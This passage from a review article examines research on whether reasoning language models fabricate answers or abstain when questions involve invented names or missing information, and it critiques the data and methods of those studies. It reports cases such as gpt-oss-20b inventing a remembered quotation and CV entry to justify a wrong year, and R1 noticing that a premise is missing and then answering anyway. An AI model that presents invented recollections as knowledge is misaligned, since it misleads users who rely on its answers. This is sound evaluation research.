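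| Model | Terms: existence | Meaning | Date | Place | Entities: existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 2.4 | 41.0 | 30.5 | 43.9 | 3.9 | 57.7 | 38.0 | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 9.4 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 59.0 | 15.2 | 66.8 | 48.5 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
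| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.6 | 10.9 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 12.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 18.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.8 | 13.7 | 6.9 | 14.1 | 8.0 | 23.5 | 33.4 | 43.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.5 | 27.6 | 4.5 | 12.8 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 16.3 | 24.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.5 | 54.6 | 32.1 | 43.7 | 17.1 | 47.8 | 20.1 | 35.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
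| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.7 | 33.2 | 20.9 | 19.3 | 22.3 | 33.7 | 37.2 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 35.0 | 2.3 | 15.8 | 29.3 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 36.2 |

At low effort, gpt-oss-20b accepted only 4% of the terms when asked whether they existed, yet named a place of origin for 73% of them. It must therefore have doubted or rejected at least two-thirds of the terms in one conversation and said where they came from in another. No other model in the table has such a wide gap between the existence question and the other questions.

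Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models fabricate more than non-reasoning ones. They tested only two reasoning models, which is little evidence for that, and Gemma 3 12B, a non-reasoning model, did worse than both on all eight measures. Neither reasoning model was tested against its non-reasoning counterpart. OpenAI never released a non-reasoning version of gpt-oss-20b. The distilled model started from Qwen2.5-32B, but the only Qwen2.5 model in the table has 7 billion weights. Size alone can make a large difference. Qwen 3 14B supplied a place for 16% of the entities and Qwen 3 32B for 43%, and the rate rose from 4% for the 8B version of Llama to 36% for the 70B version. Qwen2.5-32B might well fabricate more than the 7B model even without training on reasoning traces.

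It is also unclear whether the models not counted as reasoning models answered without reasoning. Qwen 3 models think by default and Gemini 2.5 Pro always does, but Jung and Gonen do not report a thinking setting for either family and do not count them among the reasoning models. If the Qwen 3 models were thinking, some of the lowest rates in the table come from models that reason before they answer.

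### Low effort against medium effort

The two effort settings of gpt-oss-20b make a cleaner comparison because they use the same weights. Medium effort gave a lower rate than low effort on all eight measures. Zhao and colleagues found the reverse for this model on SimpleQA, where more effort turned abstentions into wrong answers.

But at medium effort the model often kept reasoning until it hit the token limit and never answered, and the published rates exclude those cases. The last column of this table gives the range of possible rates over all the names, depending on whether none or all of the unfinished replies would have become fabrications.

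| Question | Low effort | Medium, finished replies | Finished at medium | Medium, possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms: existence | 4.1 | 2.4 | 97.9 | 2.4–4.4 |
| Terms: meaning | 54.8 | 41.0 | 80.5 | 33.0–52.5 |
| Terms: date | 55.0 | 30.5 | 51.0 | 15.6–64.5 |
| Terms: place | 72.7 | 43.9 | 24.5 | 10.8–86.2 |
| Entities: existence | 4.7 | 3.9 | 95.6 | 3.8–8.2 |
| Entities: meaning | 61.5 | 57.7 | 59.5 | 34.3–74.8 |
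| Entities: date | 56.2 | 38.0 | 48.1 | 18.3–70.2 |
| Entities: place | 80.4 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 34.8–83.3 |

For questions about the meaning of terms, the model fabricates less at medium effort than at low effort, whatever the unfinished replies would have contained. For the other questions, medium effort is probably still better, but this is less certain. For the dates of terms, the model would have had to fabricate in about 81% of the unfinished cases to match its rate at low effort, compared with 30.5% of the finished ones. However, the unfinished cases are not a random sample. They may be the names that the model found hardest to settle, and nobody knows how often it would have fabricated an answer. At high effort, it finished so few replies (none for the dates of terms) that Jung and Gonen give no rates.

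In one model, thinking longer, by one step up in effort, did not increase fabrication about invented names. Jung and Gonen, citing Gekhman and colleagues, suggest this may be because thinking helps models recall facts. That explanation doesn't fit well, since there are no facts to recall about "entermolecule chemistry". Failing to recall anything might still have prompted the model to abstain, but Jung and Gonen did not check the traces for this.

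The conflict with the SimpleQA results may come from the prompts. Zhao and colleagues told gpt-oss-20b to answer only when sure, and at low effort it often abstained as instructed, so longer thinking could turn many abstentions into answers. Without such an instruction, the model already answered most of the questions about meaning, date and place at low effort.

### Invented names and rare real ones

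Few users ask about things that a program has made up, so Jung and Gonen tested whether behaviour on invented names predicts behaviour on rare real ones. Rare real names are hard to test at scale because someone has to find the right answers. The study used real names that occur at most 15 times in Dolma and common ones that occur at least 500 times, and asked eight models the same four kinds of question about them. With two sets of names, this gave 64 combinations of model, question and set.

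Across these combinations, the abstention rate on invented names correlated at 0.755 with the rate on rare names and at 0.322 with the rate on common names. The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare names. With common names, they more often accepted that the thing existed and replied that the question didn't apply to it, for example that a concept has no particular date.

The two rates can be correlated without being equal. The correlation would be perfect even if every model abstained on exactly 20 points more of the invented names than of the rare ones. There does seem to be a gap in that direction. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) includes 350 short questions, 50 in each of seven groups. For artworks and research papers, it used the same templates for invented items and for little-known real ones, such as a painting from a local gallery or a paper with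 fewer than 50 citations. One question is which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte, an invented work. The models tended to abstain on the invented items and to guess about the real ones.

Fan and colleagues suspect that models are more tempted to guess about an obscure real title than an invented one, because the real title has left some trace in the training data. If so, questions about invented names are a reasonable way to rank models, but they overestimate how well models handle the obscure people and papers that users actually ask about.

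Their test is also one of the few with invented names that compares thinking settings. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often with thinking on, especially on the little-known real items, while DeepSeek-V3.2 showed the opposite trend. They propose that "effective" thinking makes a model more aware of the limits of its knowledge. This is hard to test because they give no way to tell whether thinking is effective other than by its results.

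### Names that the model invents itself

In all the cases above, the user supplies the false name. A model can also make one up, by citing a court case that never happened or telling a programmer to install software that doesn't exist. The main part of *HalluHard* tests for both errors in three-turn conversations. Outside the programming questions, the model has to cite a source for each factual claim. A judging model with web search then checks whether the source exists as cited and supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

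On legal questions without web search, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of its claims with thinking off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Turning thinking on changed the rate much more than raising the effort did, as with GPT-5 on SimpleQA. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% from low to high. These rates include both invented sources and real sources that don't support the claim, and the second fault is much more common. In answers to research questions by GPT-5.2 with thinking on, 28% of the claims had a faulty reference and 74% had content that the source did not support.

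The programming questions isolate invented names better, because the judge flags only packages, functions and arguments that do not exist. Fan and colleagues checked 600 replies per model in four programming languages. The table gives the percentage of replies with at least one invented name, with thinking off and on.

| Language | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir | 62.0 → 48.7 | 44.0 → 35.0 | 82.7 → 85.3 |
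| R | 47.3 → 40.0 | 39.3 → 29.3 | 60.0 → 72.0 |
| Scala | 63.3 → 41.3 | 41.3 → 34.0 | 80.0 → 81.3 |
| Python | 28.7 → 34.7 | 22.7 → 30.0 | 48.7 → 59.7 |

With thinking on, both OpenAI models fabricated less in every language except Python, where they fabricated more. DeepSeek's model fabricated more in every language. Each rate is based on about 150 replies, so differences of five or six percentage points could be chance. GPT-5's increase in Python is about that size, but all three models showed an increase there. With thinking off, all three fabricated least in Python.

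### Nonsense made of real terms

BullshitBench, published by the model-ranking company Arena, is a similar test made up of 100 nonsensical questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Three models judge whether each reply clearly rejects the question, raises some doubts or answers as if the question made sense. The rate of clear rejection ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 combinations of model and reasoning level, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate.

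Arena reports that more thinking did not reliably help models detect nonsense questions, and that extended reasoning made detection worse for most model families outside Anthropic's. It suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use a longer trace to construct an answer instead of questioning the premise. The evidence is less systematic than this summary suggests, because Arena's chart shows only models that got worse and compares each model's best thinking variant with its best non-thinking one. The questions also differ from those in PhantomBench because they combine real terms in ways that make no sense. A model can know every term in such a question and still fail to notice that it has no answer.

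## Questions that have no answer or lack needed information

To decline a question about an invented name for the right reason, a model has to recognise that it has learned nothing about that name. Other questions have no answer however much a model knows. Suppose a vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. No stored fact would supply the weight, and a careful reader can see that it is missing. If reasoning models answer such questions more often than their non-reasoning counterparts, failing to recognise what they don't know can't be the only reason they answer when they should decline.

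### Six kinds of unanswerable question

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, brought together 20 English-language datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They sorted the questions into six kinds:

| Kind | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| False premise | The question assumes something false | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? |
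| Stale | The answer may have changed since the training data ended | What is the current audience score of a TV series? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on a point of view | Who is the most innovative contemporary inventor? |
| Underspecified context | The accompanying text lacks a needed fact | A counsellor is advising Betty and James. Who wants to major in science? |
| Underspecified intent | The user's meaning is unclear | When did "we" last miss the NCAA tournament? |

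Four of the datasets cover mathematics and science. For three of these, the researchers took exam problems that began with background and deleted everything before the final question. One biology item then contained only the question "Where did they meet, and where is the chain heading?" and four pairs of places in a cell.

Kirichenko and colleagues mainly measure abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Stating a caveat, asking for clarification and correcting the premise all count as abstaining. They focus on recall because, on most datasets, the models rarely abstained on the answerable questions that were also included.

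A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether each response is an abstention. It agreed with human annotators on 88% of a test sample and caught 83% of the responses they had marked as abstentions. That sample contained only responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, so it does not show how well the judge handles reasoning models. The judge's instructions also include the label for whether the model should abstain, which could bias its judgments. Both problems make the absolute rates uncertain, but neither seems likely to produce a gap of 20 points or more between two related models.

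### Reasoning models against their originals

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. The table gives averages over all the datasets, in percent. It also includes GPT-4o and o1, which are a less closely matched pair, and two Tülu models, for which the Allen Institute for AI released a version from each stage of training.

| Comparison | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
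|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 78 → 81 | 66 → 46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B → s1.1 32B | 75 → 80 | 71 → 43 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 75 → 80 | 69 → 66 |
| Tülu 3 8B, before → after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 74 → 75 | 53 → 51 |
| Tülu 3 70B, before → after the same stage | 79 → 79 | 67 → 66 |

The paper's headline result, that reasoning training lowers abstention by 24% on average, comes from the first two pairs. The drop is in percentage points (20 for one pair and 28 for the other). The two reasoning-trained models abstained about a third less often than their originals.

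Both of these reasoning models were trained by distillation, so the result is strong evidence about distillation but much weaker evidence about models such as R1 or o1, whose training included reinforcement learning. o1 had nearly the same abstention recall as GPT-4o.

The Tülu models help fill this gap. Their developers began with supervised fine-tuning, then trained the models on people's preferences between pairs of responses, and finally used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. At both model sizes, abstention recall rose by ten points in the preference stage and fell by one or two in the last. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding clear-cut correct answers makes models worse at handling uncertain questions. The drop in the last stage fits that explanation, but it is about a tenth of the drop in the distilled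 models. The last stage also barely changed accuracy, so it may have been too little training to show what months of reinforcement learning on long traces would do.

Supervised fine-tuning made the Tülu models worse at detecting when a text lacked a needed fact. The researchers think this is probably because the training examples contained few incomplete texts.

### A larger budget and a better prompt

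Kirichenko and colleagues tested the effect of longer thinking by interrupting s1.1's reasoning after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and making it answer. With more tokens, the model solved more of the answerable mathematics and science problems. Its abstention recall did not improve on incomplete school problems and fell on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems.

One published trace suggests why a bigger token budget might not help. The problem asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall but no longer states the ladder's length or the speed of its foot. s1.1 soon wrote that the length was missing. It then tried lengths of 5, 3√2 and 6 metres, looking for one that would lead to one of the four multiple-choice options, none of which was "cannot tell", and finally chose 6√2 metres per second. More tokens let a model try more lengths.

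DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B showed the same trend on the two multiple-choice sets. On the other two sets it often stopped thinking before 512 tokens, so the larger budgets changed little. On incomplete science questions, o1's abstention recall was 63% at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high, while on the two mathematics sets it varied by no more than three points. If longer thinking were harmful, recall should have declined steadily. The jump at medium effort is hard to explain except as noise or as something in OpenAI's system that outsiders can't see.

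A prompt helped more than any reasoning budget did. The researchers wrote a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's question) telling the model to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to question faulty premises. It raised abstention in both reasoning and non-reasoning models, without making them much more likely to abstain on answerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues still doubt that a prompt can fix what they regard as an inability to reason about uncertainty. But if the problem were purely an inability, an instruction should not help at all, so some of the failure must come from how the models interpret what the user wants.

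### Doubt in the second paragraph, an answer in the last

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (a different group from the one behind *HalluHard*), studied how models fail on incomplete problems. They define a missing-premise problem through the set of answers that logically follow from the information given. Let $\mathcal{F}(P,Q)$ be the set of valid answers to question $Q$ given the premises $P$, and let $P'$ be the same premises with one left out. The problem qualifies if

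$$|\mathcal{F}(P,Q)|=1 \quad\text{and}\quad |\mathcal{F}(P',Q)|\neq 1$$

In words, the full problem has exactly one answer, and without the missing premise it has none or several.

They made such problems in several ways. They wrote 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(*a* + *b*), and paired the body of one school problem with the question of another to make 300 mismatches. They also removed one number from each of 582 problems in GSM8K, a well-known collection of school mathematics, and one premise from each of 58 competition problems. The models received no system prompt, and GPT-4o read the last two paragraphs of each response to decide whether the model had abstained. These are the abstention rates, in percent, on the three larger or simpler sets:

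| Model | Undefined formulas | Mismatched problems | GSM8K with a number removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.0 | 98.3 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.0 | 88.3 | 24.6 |
| s1.1-32B | 18.0 | 57.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0 | 84.3 | 16.5 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 96.3 | 46.9 |
| o1 | 78.0 | 99.0 | 55.7 |

Both models listed below Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, their natural counterpart, abstained less often than it did on all three sets. The clearest losses again came from distillation. R1 also did badly, but the study has no figures for DeepSeek-V3 to compare it with. o1 abstained more often than GPT-4o on these sets and twice as often on the competition problems. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that o1 does well but conclude that reasoning models in general lack critical thinking. Their table shows, however, that a model can reason at length and still abstain often.

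One GSM8K problem says that Kyle bought last year's best-selling book for 19.50 dollars and asks for its original price. GPT-4o replied that the discount was missing and offered to finish the calculation if given it. R1 wrote early in its trace that the problem gives no discount, so the original price cannot be determined. It then discussed sales tax, trick questions and other countries' pricing rules for dozens of paragraphs before assuming a 25% discount and answering 26 dollars.

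The unedited GSM8K problem specifies a 25% discount, and its answer is 26 dollars. R1 may have been trained on the problem and supplied the missing figure from memory, which would make this answer only partly invented. The same may have happened with other items, since GSM8K is public and widely copied.

R1's hesitation over the book was typical. Fan and colleagues split each response into paragraphs and had GPT-4o find the first one that doubted whether the problem could be solved. R1 expressed doubt in 95.5% of its responses to the incomplete GSM8K problems, and the doubt first appeared, on average, in the second of about 54 paragraphs. R1 abstained in only 16.5% of responses, so at least 79% expressed doubt without abstaining. s1.1 expressed doubt in every response and abstained in 16.0%. R1 also wrote about 3,250 tokens per incomplete problem, compared with about 1,230 for the complete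 versions, while GPT-4o wrote about 200 for either.

The doubt rates probably overstate how well the models recognised the flaw. GPT-4o read the paragraphs one by one until it found one that expressed doubt. The researchers admit that its verdicts were not very stable, so they repeated the check three times. They give no doubt rate for complete problems, which might also get this verdict fairly often because reasoning models hedge a good deal.

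Fan and colleagues attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers without limiting response length, and argue that distillation passes it on. To test the second claim, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 of R1's responses to the undefined formulas. The model then wrote much longer responses to GSM8K problems and abstained less on the incomplete ones. But R1 abstained on only 6% of those formulas, so nearly all the 50 examples showed a model answering a question that had no answer. The test shows how quickly a model can learn that specific behaviour, but not that traces from ordinary, solvable problems have the same effect.

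### Signs that the model could have abstained

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) claimed in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* that models detect unanswerable problems internally but answer them anyway. They tested three distilled R1 models and two Qwen3 models on 1,000 flawed competition-style problems from a set called SUM. The prompt told the models to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. Most of the models still failed to abstain on more than half of the problems.

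In their first test, the researchers interrupted the failed responses at each "wait" or paragraph break, depending on the type of failure, and made the model answer at once. Among the responses that had never reached a conclusion, more than half yielded a correct "I don't know" at one of these points, though the model had many chances per response. Since a model could produce those words by chance, the researchers also had it explain each time why the problem was unanswerable, and the explanation was often correct. This second prompt implies that the problem is flawed, so it measures whether the model can find a flaw once it knows there is one.

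For the second test, Liu and colleagues trained a probe on the model's internal activations as it reasoned through 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. They averaged the probe's predictions over all the tokens up to a given point in a trace. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% by the end for most models, compared with 50% for guessing. The activations therefore carry information about whether a problem is solvable. However, the model may already have written in the trace that a value is missing, so the probe could be detecting that written doubt. This would still be useful for catching unanswerable problems, but it is weaker evidence that the model makes a hidden judgement beyond what it writes.

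Their remedy uses the probe in two stages. At the end of each segment of reasoning, the probe estimates how likely the problem is to be unanswerable. When the estimate passes a threshold, the system inserts an instruction not to guess and to reply "I don't know" if anything necessary is undefined, and lets the model end its reasoning early. The table shows results on 284 unanswerable test problems and accuracy on 284 answerable ones, before and after the remedy.

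| Model | Abstained | Invented an answer | Never finished | Accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 27.8% → 15.7% | 55.3% → 23.4% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 25.0% → 14.8% | 53.9% → 11.3% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 16.6% → 12.4% | 36.3% → 12.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |

The models abstained much more often without retraining, and their accuracy fell by at most two or three points. On UMWP, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's abstention rate rose from 31% to 55%.

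The middle columns matter more for fabrication. Before the remedy, most failures were responses that reached the 10,000-token limit without an answer. A low abstention rate therefore doesn't mean that the model invented an answer whenever it didn't abstain, and most of the net improvement came from fewer unfinished responses. Invented answers fell by 12 points in the Llama model and by only four in Qwen3-8B.

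The researchers also tried each half of the intervention separately. When they ended the reasoning early without inserting the instruction, invented answers became more frequent than with no intervention, rising from 27.8% to 33.4% in the Llama model and from 16.6% to 30.3% in Qwen3-8B. Shorter thinking turned responses that would have gone round in circles into fabrications. A limit on thinking does not by itself make a model more honest about a missing premise, and experiments that force an answer at a fixed budget may produce some of the fabrication they measure.

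A flawed problem can also lack a question. In six cases published in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025), R1 received a problem with no question, made one up in the first paragraph of its trace, and answered it. R1 made up these questions too early for long reasoning to have been the cause.

### An irrelevant passage

R1 abstained on about one in six incomplete GSM8K problems, but it abstained almost every time in another experiment. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* gave R1 and V3 100 ordinary trivia questions, each paired with an irrelevant passage written by GPT-4o mini. V3 replied with some form of "I don't know" in 93% of cases and R1 in 94%. On this task, R1's full reasoning training had no measurable effect on abstention.

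R1's responses averaged 1,311 tokens with an irrelevant passage and 199 with a correct one. R1 also wrote far more when mathematics problems were incomplete, but with the irrelevant passages it usually acted on what it found.

The design probably explains part of the difference. The answer should be in the passage, so one reading is enough to see that it is missing. R1's traces also show it treating the passage as the authority. When a false passage said that the Arctic Circle crosses Norway at Oslo, R1 noted that this was wrong but still answered Oslo, because the question was about the passage. Both models repeated the false claim in 78% of such cases. When R1 declines to answer from an irrelevant passage, it may therefore be following the set-up more than recognizing that it doesn't know the answer, since it presumably knew the answers to many of these questions. Rates above 90% also leave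 little room for a difference between the models to appear.

There is weak evidence that thinking models are too cautious when the prompt includes documents. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), the thinking version of Qwen3-235B wrongly declined to answer 12.0% of answerable questions, compared with 8.3% for the instruction-tuned version. The rates imply a set of 108 questions, so the difference is about four questions and could easily be chance.

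### Retests on newer models

Most of these models date from 2024 and early 2025. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues repeated the comparison in September 2026 with six pairs of reasoning and instruction-tuned models, including versions of Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Falcon-H1. They used 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, which includes school problems with one variable removed. In the prompt, they warned every model that information might be missing and told it to abstain and stop if so.

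The instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at answering the others, mainly because of four of the six pairs, while the reasoning models were better at answering. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that reasoning training causes the weakness at abstaining. But their statistical test compares the gap between the two scores, which would also widen if reasoning training improved the answers and left abstention unchanged. The newer models repeat the earlier pattern in one respect. The sentences that identify the missing information come within roughly the first quarter of the trace, and the rest adds little.

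For a human baseline, the researchers recruited 126 people online and analysed responses from the 83 who passed an attention check. These participants were well above chance at judging whether questions were answerable, and they spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. All six reasoning models abstained less reliably than the participants did. But the participants chose between two buttons, "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", after seeing examples of each, whereas the models had to raise the issue of answerability in free text. The paper also reports that changing the training reward improved abstention.

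The largest models in that study have 32 billion weights. The evidence for current flagship models is thinner. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and gave them the option to abstain. In a second version, a wrong option replaced the correct one, so abstaining became the right response to every question. Abstention rose by 1.5 to 11.1 points, depending on the model, and by about five on average. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only Astra's and Fable's increases were statistically significant.

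Abstention rates differed much more between models than between the two versions of the questions. With the correct option present, two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models almost never abstained, while Astra abstained on 63.0% of questions. With the correct option removed, Astra abstained on about 74% and picked a wrong option on the rest. A high abstention rate may therefore come from general caution and be weak evidence that a model can spot unanswerable questions. The study doesn't vary thinking, so it can't show whether reasoning helps or hurts.

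### From incomplete problems to unknown entities

Much of this evidence is about mathematics and may not predict what happens when a user asks about an obscure person. But in AbstentionBench, s1.1 and the distilled Llama model must have lost a good deal of abstention on questions outside mathematics and science too. Their abstention fell by an average of 28 and 20 points respectively. If all 20 datasets count equally and only the four on mathematics and science had changed, s1.1 would have had to fall 140 points on those four, which is impossible, and the distilled Llama model would have had to go from always abstaining to never abstaining on them.

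Models probably find it harder to notice that they lack information when a question is about an unknown entity. In an incomplete calculation, R1 reaches a step that needs a discount rate it doesn't have. A model that writes that an invented author was born in 1962 reaches no such step, and its reasoning can continue as if it had remembered the year. The very high rates of early doubt on incomplete problems are therefore a poor guide to how often a model will doubt an unfamiliar name.

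Acting on a doubt seems more likely to work the same way in both cases, because a model that has learned to always give a definite answer could do so for any question. On PhantomBench, gpt-oss-20b denied that invented terms existed and yet said where they came from, which looks like the same failure to act on a doubt. But more reasoning effort seemed to reduce this inconsistency, whereas a larger reasoning budget did not make s1.1 abstain more often on incomplete problems.

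Even the part of AbstentionBench closest to unknown entities, a set of true-or-false questions about fictional species, doesn't test whether a model recognises that it has never learned anything about a species. The prompt lists some properties of related species, and the model can tell whether to abstain by reading whether the list settles the question. Asking about a fictional species without such a list would test whether the model recognises its own lack of knowledge.

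None of these studies gave one hybrid model both incomplete problems and invented names, with thinking on and off and the same invitation to abstain each time. If thinking lowered the model's abstention rate by a similar amount on both, the mathematics results would be an easy way to predict fabrication. Until someone runs this direct test, the results on incomplete problems are best read as evidence that reasoning training can make models less likely to point out missing information they have noticed, particularly if the models are distilled.

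## What the reasoning text shows before a fabricated answer

On incomplete problems, R1 often wrote early in its trace that a number was missing and then answered anyway. A question about an obscure fact has no such visible gap, because the model can always come up with another year or name to consider. A few studies have examined what models write before giving wrong answers to such questions.

### One question at two effort levels

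Zhao and colleagues publish two of gpt-oss-20b's traces for the same SimpleQA question, which asks when University of Toronto computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of AAAI, an association of AI researchers. The prompt told the model to answer only if it was sure. The correct year is 1993.

At low effort, the trace is a few lines long. The model considers 2011, 2012 and 2014, leans towards 2012, writes that it is uncertain and declines to answer.

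At high effort, the trace is about a thousand words long. It begins with the same kind of guessing (2008, then 2004, then 2008 again). The year 2005 first appears about a fifth of the way through, as another guess with a question mark, and soon afterwards the model writes that AAAI recognised Mylopoulos "maybe in 2005". It then claims to recall reading a sentence to that effect, which it puts in quotation marks. Next it writes that his CV may list the fellowship under 2005 and treats this as support. Later it writes that AAAI's list of Fellows might include him under 2005, and a few lines on it writes that the list "indeed" does. Finally it writes "I'm fairly sure it's 2005" and gives that answer.

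The model had no search tool, so it did not consult the CV or the list. The trace mentions 2005 about thirty times, but the only evidence in it for that year is the model's own earlier text. The model also returns to the need to be certain about ten times, and each time it produces another recollection instead of declining to answer. The instruction to answer only when sure led to "I don't know" at low effort, but at high effort it may have prompted the model to seek reassurance, though one trace can't establish that.

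The model also ruled out the right answer by inventing a fact. It wrote early on that AAAI named its first Fellows in 2001, which would mean nobody could have received the award in 1993. It later wrote that this first group included Allen Newell, who died in 1992.

Zhao and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. Their other published pair of traces, from FRAMES, fits the description less well. The question asks for the central antagonist of a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* released ten years earlier. The correct answer is Handsome Jack. At both effort levels, the model dated *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* to 2024, although it came out in 2022. At low effort, it could not sort out the developer's other games and declined to answer. At high effort, it chose a 2014 game and answered with an alien ship called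 "The Ark", citing Wikipedia for the plot. Near the end of this longer reasoning, it considered the correct pair of games, *Borderlands 2* (2012) and *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* (2022), but mistakenly rejected it because "2022 is not 10 years prior".

### Where the wrong answer first appears

To go beyond single cases, Zhao and colleagues located the point at which gpt-oss-20b's wrong final answer first appeared in each trace. They expressed it as a percentage of the trace's length:

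| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 45.7% | 17.2% |
| FRAMES | 68.2% | 26.3% |

At high effort, the wrong answer was also repeated more often after it first appeared. Zhao and colleagues conclude that wrong answers appear earlier with longer reasoning and that the rest of the trace then reinforces them.

The wrong answers come earlier only relative to the length of the trace. On SimpleQA, the model's traces grew more than eightfold between low and high effort. If a low-effort trace had 100 tokens and a high-effort one 800, the wrong answer would first appear at about token 46 in the first and token 138 in the second, three times as late. The text after that first mention would grow more, from 54 tokens to about 660. Most of the additional text therefore comes after the model has written down the answer it will give.

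Confirmation bias could produce these figures, but so could other processes. Mentioning an answer doesn't necessarily mean the model believes it. In the Mylopoulos trace, 2005 first appeared as one candidate among several. If a model lists its candidates early and then spends a long time choosing between them, its final answer will have appeared early even if the choice was unbiased. Correct answers might show the same pattern, but Zhao and colleagues located first mentions only for incorrect ones. The two effort levels also cover different sets of wrong answers, because at high effort the model attempted many questions that it had declined at low effort.

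### False facts along the way

Gekhman and colleagues provide much more data on whether traces with invented details more often end in wrong answers. They reused the facts they had extracted for the priming experiments, from 100 Gemini 2.5 Flash traces per question, and had the same model check each fact separately using web search. Those facts excluded any statement linking the answer to the question, so a wrong answer did not automatically count as a false fact.

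They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was false. They dropped traces that contained no facts or whose facts the checker could not judge. These are the shares of traces that ended in a correct answer:

| | Clean traces | Hallucinated traces |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

The checker is probably accurate, but this has not been proven. The researchers read 20 of its verdicts and agreed with all of them, which is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%. The checker also had instructions to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence for it, so it could count an obscure but true fact as a hallucination.

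The gap between clean and hallucinated traces could arise even if the false facts did no harm. When a model knows little about a person, it will get more of the surrounding facts wrong and will also be less likely to know the answer. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared clean and hallucinated traces for the same question. They kept questions with at least ten traces of each kind and excluded those on which both kinds were always right or always wrong. They plotted each question's share of correct answers among clean traces on the horizontal axis and among hallucinated traces on the vertical axis, then fitted a line. They argue that the slope should be 1 if false facts made no difference. It was 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions.

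Much of the pooled gap is therefore probably due to difficulty. What remains may be smaller than the slopes suggest, because random error in the horizontal values flattens a fitted line. Suppose that false facts had no effect, that the true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each question had only ten clean traces. The expected slope is the variance of the true rates divided by that variance plus the sampling error:

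$$\frac{1/12}{1/12+1/60}\approx 0.83$$

That is about the slope they found. With 50 clean traces per question the expected slope would be 0.96, so the expected slope depends on how many traces most questions had. A better test would be to take the difference between the two shares for each question and average it across questions, because random error does not bias that average.

A false fact in a trace and a wrong answer could both follow from an earlier mistake, such as confusing a person with a namesake, so even a clear difference within questions would not show that the false fact caused the wrong answer. To establish the cause, someone would have to insert false facts into traces and compare the answers. The priming experiments by Gekhman and colleagues came close by showing that supplying a trace's facts improves recall, but they did not compare true facts with false ones. The audit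 also counted only correct answers, so it can't separate fabrications from abstentions.

### Repeated ideas and answers that depart from the trace

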